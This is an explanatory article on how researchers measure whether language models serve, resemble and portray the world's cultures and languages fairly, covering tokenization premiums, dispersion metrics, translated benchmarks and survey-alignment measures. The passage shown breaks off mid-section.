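# Measuring how fairly language models represent cultures and languages

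## What it means for a language model to represent a culture

Since about 2020, researchers have proposed many ways to measure whether large language models treat the world's cultures and languages fairly. Some of these metrics compare how well a model works in different languages. Others compare the opinions it expresses with survey results, or assess how it describes the people of a country. The same model can score as fair on one metric and unfair on another without either metric being wrong, because "representing a culture" can mean several different things.

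A large language model is the most common kind of foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model writes fluently but tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including objectionable ones, as Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. The second stage, post-training, adjusts how the model behaves. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paid annotators rank alternative answers to a prompt, and the developer merges their rankings, for example by majority vote. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any answer. The developer then tunes the language model to make high-scoring answers more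 likely.

### Where cultural imbalance enters

Imbalance can enter through the text a model learns from and through the people whose feedback shapes it.

The text available for training language models is unevenly distributed across languages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* lists English as the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish, the next most common, as the language of 6.0%. FineWeb2, a popular training collection, holds more than 4 billion web documents in languages other than English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) states that Russian accounts for 13.3% of these documents and all African languages together for less than 0.5%. The amount of text also varies widely among African languages. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that gives existing models further training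 in African languages, found 5.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Afrikaans in three large collections, 2.9 billion of Swahili and only 258 million of Yoruba, a Nigerian language with tens of millions of speakers.

The annotators are a much smaller group, and outsiders know less about them. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the published documents of six model families to find out who the annotators were. OpenAI used 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. All spoke English; 53% were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Anthropic's annotators for the work behind its first Claude model all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. OpenAI published nothing comparable for GPT-4 or later models up to GPT-5. Developers also increasingly have a model do the ranking using principles they have written, so whoever writes the principles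 makes the cultural choice instead of the annotators.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training matters more, seemingly because they measured different things. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested over 780 snapshots of models at different points in training. It checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one about lazy people in Italy, than to the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In OLMo 2 1B, a small model, the preference for stereotypes formed within the first 7% of pre-training and barely changed after that.

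Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found nearly the reverse for geopolitics. They described incidents between two countries to seven models, before and after post-training, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral. Post-training moved six of the seven in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. With only seven models, this pattern could be luck (p = 0.125). Bladon and Bent also concede that the untuned models may have preferences that the test did not detect.

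A controlled experiment strengthens the evidence that feedback data influences models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then post-trained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. On questions covered in training, the models leaned further towards the favoured group than the mixture did. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this exaggeration, but they still leaned towards that group.

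Language models seem to learn stereotypes mostly from the text they are trained on, but they can also learn to favour one country or party from the feedback used to train them. A good score on a test for stereotypes therefore gives little reason to expect a good score on a test for national or political bias, or the reverse.

### Four senses of "represent"

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin cleared up a similar confusion about parliaments in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by separating standing for people from acting for them. A random sample of voters stands for the electorate because it resembles the electorate, while a lawyer can act for a client without resembling them at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, a likeness is judged by its accuracy and an agent by whether the results serve the people represented. Pitkin also described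 a formal side to representation, which covers how representatives get their position and whether the people they represent can punish or remove them. An elected member may meet these formal conditions and still do the job badly.

"Standing for" can be further divided into portraying someone and acting on their behalf. If a painter represents a king as a tyrant, a complaint about the painting is about how it portrays him. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that German has separate verbs for the two senses, *darstellen* for portraying and *vertreten* for acting on someone's behalf.

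A language model can represent a group in four senses, which are adapted from Pitkin's but do not match her list one for one. The model can resemble the group, in that its answers to opinion questions follow the same pattern as the group's. It can portray the group in a story or a description. It can serve the group's members by working well for them. Finally, the group can have a say in how the model behaves.

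A chatbot can resemble a group in its survey answers and still fail to serve a member of that group. Suppose a chatbot has done well on a survey test because its answers about how far grown children should defer to their parents are distributed much as Nigerians' answers are. Adunni, an invented user in Ibadan, writes to it in Yoruba for advice because her brother is getting married and the two families disagree about the guest list. The chatbot replies in clumsy Yoruba, mixes up who is related to whom, and tells her nothing she can use. The survey test did not detect these problems.

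There is some evidence that such a failure is realistic. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about national statistics, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria, with each question asked about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. This design distinguishes facts a model doesn't know from facts it knows but can't give in another language. On British and American statistics, where the models got about half the answers right in English, switching to Yoruba lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 percentage points. Everyday culture is probably more like those British and American facts than like Nigerian statistics, which the models mostly did not know in any language, because in a separate English test covering all 54 African countries, the best model answered 96% of the culture questions correctly. A chatbot may well know what Adunni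 needs but fail to provide it in the language she uses.

The opposite could equally happen: the chatbot could give Adunni excellent advice in fluent Yoruba while its default answers to questions about family and religion match those of a graduate student in Boston. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since a good wedding planner need not share her clients' faith. But if a Boston novelist asks the same chatbot for a scene at a Yoruba wedding, it might fill the scene with stock figures. That would be a failure of portrayal, and Adunni would not see it in her own conversation.

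Having a say is the hardest of the four to judge from a model's output, because it depends on how people made the model. Coyne describes three roles that annotators may play. They may act as an extension of the designers, guessing what the designers would have answered. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what their community thinks. Or they may hold some authority, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even when the developer disagrees. If a company hired a hundred Yoruba speakers, checked their work against its own answers and dropped anyone who differed too much, the speakers would have no say in the model despite working on it. For annotators to have authority, Coyne thinks they should be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must probably have agreed to be bound by their decisions.

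Some proposals deliberately combine these senses of representation by having a model act for a person because it resembles them. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) discusses attempts to train models as proxies that take part in democratic processes on a person's behalf. One attempt predicts individual preferences from survey data on Brazil's 2022 election. Pitkin's distinction suggests caution, because predicting someone's vote accurately does not give a model permission to cast it.

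### Measuring culture by proxy

All four senses assume that someone can say which culture is in question, but researchers seldom try to. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture, though a few used phrases such as "the way of life of a collective group of people". Instead, each paper's choice of data determined what "culture" meant in it. Adilazuarda and colleagues call these stand-ins for culture proxies. They think using proxies is sensible, since nobody can put culture itself into a dataset, but they object that researchers rarely say which proxy they are using.

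They sort the proxies into two kinds. A demographic proxy identifies the people, by region, language, religion, age or class. A semantic proxy identifies the subject matter, such as food, etiquette, or emotions and values. Most studies involve both. For example, a test about festivals in Indonesia uses the country as a demographic proxy and festivals as a semantic one. The coverage is narrow. Region served as a proxy in 37 of 90 papers, language in 35, and both in 17. Of the 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 dealt with emotions and values. None dealt with kinship or pronouns, though a model would probably need both to advise Adunni.

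Each proxy also misrepresents people. A country proxy averages Adunni with Igbo and Hausa speakers in Nigeria. A language proxy counts her only when she writes in Yoruba, though her background is the same when she writes in English. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviewed over 50 papers and found that researchers still approximate culture by countries, languages, values surveys, food and rituals, each of which gives only a partial view. Anthropologists have a deeper objection. They call such data "thin" description because it records what people do or answer without their own account of why.

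Many studies focus on values partly because the data already exist. The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has completed seven waves of interviews, covering almost 120 societies. In each society it interviews a representative national sample, using a standard questionnaire on topics including religion, family, work, politics and tolerance. Researchers can easily turn a survey item into a prompt. Adilazuarda and colleagues reproduce a typical prompt, which asks whether people in a named country believe that claiming government benefits without being entitled to them is never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between. The researcher then compares the model's choice with what people in that country told the interviewers. If the prompt leaves out the country, it tests whose answers the model gives by default. In both versions, the model's answers also depend on the wording and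 layout of the prompt, so a difference between countries may come partly from the phrasing.

### What a metric consists of

A fairness metric for cultures has four parts: a quantity, such as the share of correct answers or the closeness of two sets of opinions; a reference that defines what counts as correct or close; a set of groups; and a rule that combines the groups' scores into one result. If q₁, q₂, …, qₙ are the scores of n groups, each measured against the reference, the metric is R(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ), where the rule R might be the average, the lowest score, or the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

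*NaijaFacts* shows that measured unfairness depends on how the groups are chosen. It scores models' accuracy against official statistics, and the gap in accuracy between groups can serve as the measure of unfairness. If the groups are the five languages and all the questions concern Nigeria, the average model scores about 20% in English and 11% in Yoruba, a gap of 9 points. If the groups are the three countries and all the questions are in English, the same models have a gap of 30 points, more than three times as large. The language gap alone would also make the models look fairest on Nigeria, where they are least accurate. That gap is smaller for Nigeria than for Britain or the United States only because the models' accuracy on Nigeria is already so low in English that it has little room to fall in other languages.

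Choosing the reference can be harder still. Official statistics can provide the reference for a birth rate, but for advice to Adunni it might be a national survey, the judgement of Yoruba speakers her age, or her own satisfaction a month later. A model could score well against one of these and badly against another.

None of the four parts determines what a fair result would be. Equality means that every group has the same level of some measured quantity, while equity means that the quantity is distributed fairly, which may not mean equally. Liu and colleagues, for instance, score a model by how often its output matches the majority view of one group rather than the other, and they treat 0.5 as equal alignment. If that group makes up 70% of the population, someone could argue that 0.7 is the fair score because it gives equal weight to people rather than to groups.

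Making languages equal on one measure can also require treating them unequally on another. *AfriqueLLM* repeated its Yoruba text five times in training and used its Afrikaans text once, so that Yoruba, which had less text, would carry similar weight.

In a January 2026 workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues called for "multidisciplinary fairness metrics", and researchers already borrow widely from other disciplines. The large surveys come from sociology and political science. Cross-cultural psychology provides scales of values and tests of whether a question means the same thing in Lagos as in Oslo. Anthropology provides "thick" description, which includes people's own explanations of what they do, and a method for working out what the members of a group agree on. Researchers also apply economists' measures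 of income inequality to test scores. Political philosophy provides Pitkin's distinctions and a long-running argument about what makes a distribution fair.

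## Equal quality across languages

The simplest idea of fairness for a language model is that it should work equally well in every language. Someone who asks a question in Yoruba, for example, should get as good an answer as they would in English. This standard concerns how well a model serves people, not whether it resembles them or how it portrays them. Researchers usually check it by giving a model the same test in several languages and comparing its scores.

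### Where the scores stand

The best-known test of this kind is MMLU, which was written in English and has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extended it to 42 languages. On this test, the strongest models score nearly as well in other languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for its Claude models, gives each model's score in 14 languages as a percentage of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.8% in Spanish, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. In an earlier version of the page, which covered older models under different settings, no model scored above 80.3% in Yoruba.

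The remaining differences for Fable 5.2 are too small to interpret. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score, which is more than the whole shortfall in Yoruba. The gap is real in smaller models, though. Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 98.1% of its English score in Spanish but only 87.0% in Yoruba. That may sound mild, but if Haiku answered 90% of the English questions correctly, it would get 10 in 100 wrong in English and about 22 in 100 wrong in Yoruba. (Anthropic does not give the English scores themselves. For a sense of the level, Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* lists 93.2% for Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on a shorter version of the test.)

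Anthropic's table also covers only fifteen languages, and picking one of four answers is easier than translating a difficult passage. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, includes a set of hard translations for languages with little digital text. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.92 for Maltese but 0.62 for Fijian and 0.63 for Quechua. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its high setting, ranged similarly, from 0.88 for Maltese to 0.64 for Quechua. Nearly equal scores on a multiple-choice exam in fairly widely spoken languages are therefore weak evidence that a model will perform nearly equally in other languages or on harder tasks.

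### The price of the same text

Two people can get equally good answers and still pay different amounts for them. Providers charge by the token, and models write their answers token by token. The context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, also has a limit in tokens. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, learns its vocabulary from a sample of text. It usually keeps a common English word whole and cuts a word from a rarer language into several pieces. Researchers call the resulting surcharge the tokenization premium:

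P(language) = tokens for a text in that language ÷ tokens for the same text in English

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens for the same news articles across 124 translations, using the tokenizers of widely used models. The median language needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. Khmer needed 2.4 times as many with Google's Gemma 3 and 14.3 times as many with the tokenizer of the French company Mistral. French had its lowest ratio to English, 1.31, with Mistral's tokenizer. Chinese had its lowest with the tokenizer of China's DeepSeek, needing 5% fewer tokens than English. How many extra tokens a language needs depends heavily on what the developer chose to put in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

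A language's script also affects its tokenization premium. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that the premium for Tamasheq, a Berber language, is far lower when the text is in Latin letters instead of Tifinagh. But languages written in Latin letters can still have high premiums. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) compared a handful of languages and found that Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, had the highest premium on GPT-4o's tokenizer. Yoruba's accents and its scarcity in the training text probably both contribute.

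Published premiums differ in what they measure. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted tokens in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With o200k, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, Yoruba needed 3.1 times as many tokens as English and Zulu 1.6 times. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) used the same tokenizer but found a higher premium for Zulu (2.26) than for Yoruba (1.85). The two studies used different texts, but the order probably reversed mainly because Somide compares tokens per word. Zulu puts into one long word what English spreads over several, so counting tokens per word inflates Zulu's premium. Câmara's method is the better guide to cost, because people who pay for a chatbot want to convey a message, however many words it takes.

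The two methods give similar figures for Amharic, 6.8 and 7.4. At equal prices per token, an Ethiopian business running an Amharic chatbot on such a model pays about seven times what it would pay in English. Its customers wait about seven times as long for a full reply, and the context window holds about a seventh as much text. Câmara and Serval are both developing tokenizers, which gives them a reason to emphasize the problem, but anyone can repeat their counts on the public tokenizers.

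The token premium may also come with worse answers. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy across 16 African languages, but scarce training text could cause both. The same paper estimates that doubling the tokens quadruples the cost of training, because computation grows with the square of the text's length. That estimate is probably too high because, as Serval points out, only one part of the computation grows that way.

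A low premium is not always a good sign either, because a developer can lower it by making the tokenizer split English into more tokens. Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of French and English. With no French in the mixture, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. When a quarter of the mixture was French, this premium fell to 1.17. With only French, it fell to about 0.75, but largely because English now needed many more tokens. Premiums can also mislead when comparing commercial tokenizers. The one in recent Claude models has a lower French premium (1.45) than Meta's Llama 3 (1.58), yet it splits all text into more tokens. It turned the French articles into 122,000 tokens, while Mistral's produced 71,000. Because token counts differ this much, a buyer should compare what each model charges for a whole document.

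### Four measures of spread

A premium compares one language with English. Researchers use dispersion measures, several of which are also used to study incomes, to describe how much scores vary across a whole set of languages. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be a model's scores in n languages and m their mean.

- Best-worst gap = highest score − lowest score
- Min-max ratio = lowest score ÷ highest score
- Coefficient of variation (CV) = s ÷ m, where s = √(Σᵢ(xᵢ − m)² ÷ n) is the standard deviation
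- Gini coefficient = ΣᵢΣⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²m)

The gap and the ratio use only the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. The CV measures how far scores typically lie from the mean, as a fraction of the mean. The Gini coefficient compares every language with every other and averages the differences. When all scores are equal, the ratio is 1 and the other three measures are 0. The formulas work on any set of scores, including how accurately a model imitates each country's survey answers, which the Representational Equality Index is based on.

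Consider three invented models tested in four languages.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 90, 85, 80, 45 | 72, 70, 68, 66 | 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| Mean | 75 | 69 | 40 |
| Best-worst gap | 45 | 6 | 0 |
| Min-max ratio | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1 |
| CV | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Gini | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |

Model A's scores differ from its mean of 75 by 15, 10, 5 and −30. The squares of these differences add up to 1,250, a quarter of that is 312.5, and its square root is 17.7. Dividing by the mean gives a CV of 0.24. Some researchers divide by n − 1 instead of n, which raises the CV to 0.27, so CVs from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same divisor. For the Gini coefficient, the six pairs of languages differ by 5, 10, 45, 5, 40 and 35, or 140 in total. Counting each pair twice, as the formula requires, gives 280, and dividing by 2 × 16 × 75 = 2,400 gives 0.12.

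Model C is perfectly equal on every measure, but it performs worse than both A and B in every language. A developer could improve A's result on all four equality measures by making the model worse in its three best languages. Any measure of spread therefore needs to be reported alongside the level of performance. Even then, the choice between A and B stays open, because A performs better in three languages and B scores 21 points higher in the fourth.

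Another weakness of the CV is that one weak language among fifteen barely changes it. Across the fifteen languages in Anthropic's table, the CV is about 0.003 for Fable 5.2 and 0.03 for Haiku 5.5. Haiku's CV is about the same as model B's, although Haiku's Yoruba score is 13% below its English score and B's worst score is only 8% below its best. The gap and the ratio do reflect a single weak language, but they don't measure the languages between the best and the worst. Adding languages can worsen them but never improve them, so a researcher who tests only major languages will get a flattering result.

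### Counting speakers or counting languages

So far every language has counted the same, however many people speak it. Suppose the four languages have 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the speakers. Weighted by speakers, model A's average is 84.75 and model B's is 70.5. A's lead grows from 6 points to more than 14 because few people speak the language in which it fails.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, built a family of metrics that covers both ways of counting. The utility u of a technology in a language is its score divided by the best possible score. The demand d for a language with n speakers is

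d = n^τ ÷ (the sum of n^τ over all languages)

and the overall metric, M, adds up d × u over all languages. It runs from 0, where nobody benefits, to 1, where every language has perfect technology. The exponent τ (tau) sets the weighting. At τ = 1 each speaker counts equally, at τ = 0 each language counts equally, and values in between are compromises. At τ = 0.5, model A gets 0.81 and model B 0.70.

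A beats B at every value of τ from 0 to 1. The exponent changes how much each language's score counts but does not penalize unevenness, so M cannot replace a dispersion measure. M is more useful for deciding where to direct effort. For example, A's developer might have to choose between gaining 5 points in the largest language and gaining 10 in the smallest. If languages are weighted by their number of speakers, the first option adds 2.5 points to the average and the second adds 0.5. If all languages are weighted equally, the first adds 1.25 points and the second adds 2.5.

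Blasi and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. Weighting languages by their number of speakers put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish among the priorities, although technology already served them fairly well. Intermediate values of τ favoured languages that were both large and badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Weighting all languages equally (τ = 0) favoured those of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. The score covers all of the world's roughly 6,500 languages, so a technology tested in only fifteen scores very low at τ = 0. This prevents a short list of tested languages from inflating the score, but it treats untested languages much like those in which the technology fails. The formula does not settle which weighting is fair.

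Speaker numbers are only a guess at demand. A company might prefer to weight languages by actual use, but people in richer countries use language models more. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the World Bank's Atlas of Global Development, report that in May 2025 people in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often, per internet user, as people in low-income countries. They visited it 8 times as often as people in lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as often as people in upper-middle-income ones. Language is only one likely reason for these gaps. In low-income countries, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of an average person's total budget, and in 2023 fewer than 5% of people there used basic digital services such as email and web search. If a developer weighted languages by traffic, people who can't afford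 to use the model would hardly count, and the model would be unlikely to become more useful to them.

The amount of text available in a language is also a poor guide to need. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) points out that languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Blasi and colleagues found a similar pattern in research, where the approximate GDP of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did.

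### Comparing a model with its peers

Published scores come from different tests that cover different languages, so simple averages can be misleading. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) analysed 11 datasets in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Haitian Creole appears in only one of them, an easy one, and its average score of 73.0 puts it tenth among 53 languages, ahead of Spanish and German. Their method tries to separate how well models handle a language from how hard its tests are.

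They first fit a statistical model to all the scores:

score = μ + α(language) + β(task) + u(model) + error

Here μ is a baseline, α is how much higher or lower models tend to score in a given language, β is the same for a given task, and u is how strong each model is. Dropping the last two terms gives the performance potential, μ + α + β, the expected score of an average model on that task in that language. Replacing β with its average over all tasks gives the language potential, the score of a typical model on a typical task in that language. Haitian Creole's language potential is 58.5, which moves it from 10th place to 34th.

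Next they divide each actual score by the performance potential to get the performance realisation ratio (PRR). A PRR of 1.1 means that the model scored 10% higher than expected for that language and task. A model's mean PRR measures its overall performance, and the CV of its PRRs measures how unevenly it performs.

Hu and colleagues applied this to 1,364 published scores for 13 models and model variants, all from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 had a mean PRR of 1.07 and a CV of 0.23. The much smaller mBERT had a slightly lower mean PRR, 1.04, but was more even across languages, with a CV of 0.19. They conclude that better models are not always fairer. The comparison is imperfect because mBERT had extra training for each task, while GPT-4 only saw a few examples in its prompt. A model can also do well on both measures. TuLRv6-XXL had the highest mean PRR (1.35) and was more even than mBERT. OpenAI's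 models improved on both measures from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4, with the CV falling from 0.46 to 0.23.

Hu and colleagues call a model fair if it lets every language reach the level that is realistic with today's resources. The main weakness of their method is that they infer this level from existing models, so it misses any failure that all models share. For example, their estimated language potential is 77.7 for English and 22.9 for Wolof, a language of Senegal. A model with exactly these scores would have a PRR of 1 in both languages and a CV of 0, so it would count as perfectly even although its Wolof score is less than a third of its English score.

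Improving the weaker language can make this metric worse. Suppose a developer doubles the Wolof score to 45.8 while the English score and the reference stay the same. The PRRs are now 1 for English and 2 for Wolof, and their CV rises from 0 to 0.33. By this metric the model has become less fair, although Wolof speakers have gained a great deal and nobody has lost anything. The CV of the raw scores would have fallen from 0.54 to 0.26.

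The PRR is still useful for the narrower question of whether one developer neglects a language more than its competitors do, and the language potentials reveal failures that the ratio hides. The potentials also seem fairly stable, since 50 shared languages ranked in much the same order on a second benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.87). But as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, this consistency does not yet show that a lower CV means fairer service for the people using a model.

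### What a translated test measures

All of these calculations assume that the test is equally suitable in every language, which is doubtful for translated tests. Singh and colleagues had annotators examine 2,850 of the original MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three annotators per question. They labelled a question culturally sensitive if answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, and culturally agnostic if not. By majority vote, 28% were sensitive. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western and 1.1% African. Nearly three quarters of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States. All the questions in one subject, on moral judgement, are about moral standards "in the US".

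A question about America is still about America after it is translated into Yoruba. Equal scores across languages on a test with largely American content are useful because they show that the model understands each language, but they don't show that it knows what a Yoruba speaker is likely to ask about.

Bad translation causes a different problem. Garbled questions lower a model's score in a language, so the model looks worse at that language than it is. Human reviewers changed 36.9% of the machine-translated questions they checked, and 16 of the 41 translations in Global-MMLU are still entirely machine-translated.

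Singh and colleagues also compared how 14 models ranked on each kind of question. Relative to the full sample, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones. This may be a sign that cultural content distorts rankings, as they argue, but the neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to stay close to the full-sample ranking. The sensitive set is also smaller, which makes its rankings noisier, and it draws heavily on the humanities, so the ranking comparison is a less firm result than the count of American questions.

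One alternative is to use each country's existing exams. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes INCLUDE, a benchmark built from such exams, with questions on local history, politics and geography. Bagheri Nezhad similarly reports that, for Danish, automatically translated data was inadequate for testing cultural awareness and material from native speakers worked better.

However, the questions in local exams differ between languages, so if a model scores 80 on a Danish exam and 60 on a Nigerian one, the Nigerian exam may simply be harder. If each exam exists in only one language, the statistical model of Hu and colleagues cannot separate α from β, because the two always occur together. Local exams are therefore better suited to comparing models within one language, while carefully translated neutral questions are safer for comparing languages. This is a good reason to follow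 Singh and colleagues' advice and report the two kinds of question separately. Anthropic's table gives a single figure for each language.

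## Matching the survey answers of different populations

A question about how much people trust their families has no right answer, unlike a chemistry question, which has the same right answer in every language. Researchers therefore use survey results as the reference. A model resembles a country if its answers are spread across the options in the same proportions as the country's. Researchers can measure this resemblance without deciding whether a model should mirror a population.

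Some studies test a model's default answers, while others ask it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a young woman from Ethiopia. The two methods can give different results. A model whose default answers resemble those of graduates in Boston might still accurately predict what young Ethiopian women think.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

This approach developed in 2023 with two datasets. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced one of them, OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. The paper compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 groups, such as Democrats and people over 65. On most topics, the models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of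 a group narrowed the gap only modestly. Santurkar and colleagues intended the dataset for probing models and warned against indiscriminately optimizing models for it.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. By default, the Anthropic model tested gave answers most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards those of its people, sometimes much too far. When asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned a probability of 73.9% to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russians had chosen. Asking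 in Russian without naming Russia still produced answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians.

Comparing answers in this way requires a measure of distance between two response distributions. The most common one is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD. Let pᵢ be the share of a population that chose option i, qᵢ the share the model gives it, and mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) ÷ 2 the value halfway between them. Then

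JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

Each sum measures how far one of the distributions lies from the halfway point, and an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Subtracting the JSD from 1 gives a similarity score.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable because the papers calculate similarity differently. Durmus and colleagues subtract the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from 1, so a JSD of 0.28 gives a similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.72 without the square root. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance because survey options usually have an order. Suppose everyone in a population answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers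 "not at all", but the JSD is 1 in both cases. On a four-point scale, the Wasserstein distance gives similarities of 0.67 and 0. Because the JSD ignores order, it is poorly suited to the ten-point scales that are common in the World Values Survey.

### An equality index for 59 countries

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether models simulate countries equally well. It tested nine open models from 2023 and 2024 on 160 World Values Survey questions that interviewers had asked in all 59 countries.

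Jian and colleagues first divided each country's respondents into subpopulations by two traits out of gender, age, education and income, such as Ethiopians aged 18 to 24 with a high income. They kept the 2,420 subpopulations with more than ten respondents. In the prompt, they told the model that it belonged to one of these subpopulations, posed a survey question and asked for a single letter. They treated the probabilities that the model gave to each letter as the subpopulation's predicted answers. Accuracy on a question is 1 − JSD. They averaged it within each of 11 topics, such as religion or trust, then over the topics, and finally over a country's subpopulations.

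Their Representational Equality Index is the coefficient of variation of the 59 country scores so, despite its name, a higher index means less equality. They also report a composite, √(average JSD × index), for which lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Equality index | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.0486 | 0.113 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.0286 | 0.096 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.0430 | 0.124 |
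| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.0451 | 0.130 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.627 | 0.0363 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.0450 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.0546 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.0446 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.0526 | 0.156 |

Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3 did about equally well with 8 billion parameters and with 70 billion, and the largest Qwen model had the most unequal scores of all.

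The composite ranks ChatGLM3-6B first, which is hard to defend. The published gaps and ratios imply that GLM-4-9B scores about 0.66 in its worst country and 0.80 in its best, while ChatGLM3-6B scores about 0.62 and 0.71. GLM-4-9B is more accurate at both ends but ranks lower because its range is wider. Jian and colleagues added the composite so that a uniformly poor model would not look good, but it doesn't fully prevent this, since a model that scored 0.40 in every country would get a composite of 0, the best possible result.

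The ranking of models by equality is also unstable. When Jian and colleagues weighted questions equally instead of topics, the ranking by accuracy hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the ranking by equality changed much more (0.57). In a second survey, covering 20 countries, GLM-4-9B was again the most accurate model, but Mistral replaced ChatGLM3-6B as the most equal.

The evidence for differences between countries is stronger. Models matched the answers of populations in North America, Australia and Europe more accurately than those of populations in Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's GDP per person, internet use, capacity for innovation and quality of government. It was also higher in countries that psychologists class as individualist and lower in those where people more readily accept inequalities of power. These traits tend to occur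 together, so the correlations cannot show which of them matters, and Jian and colleagues do not present any of them as a cause.

### What a coin flip would score

Jian and colleagues use Iraq to illustrate the inequality. About 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis said in the survey that they trust their family completely. GLM-4-9B gave this answer a probability of about 40% for both countries.

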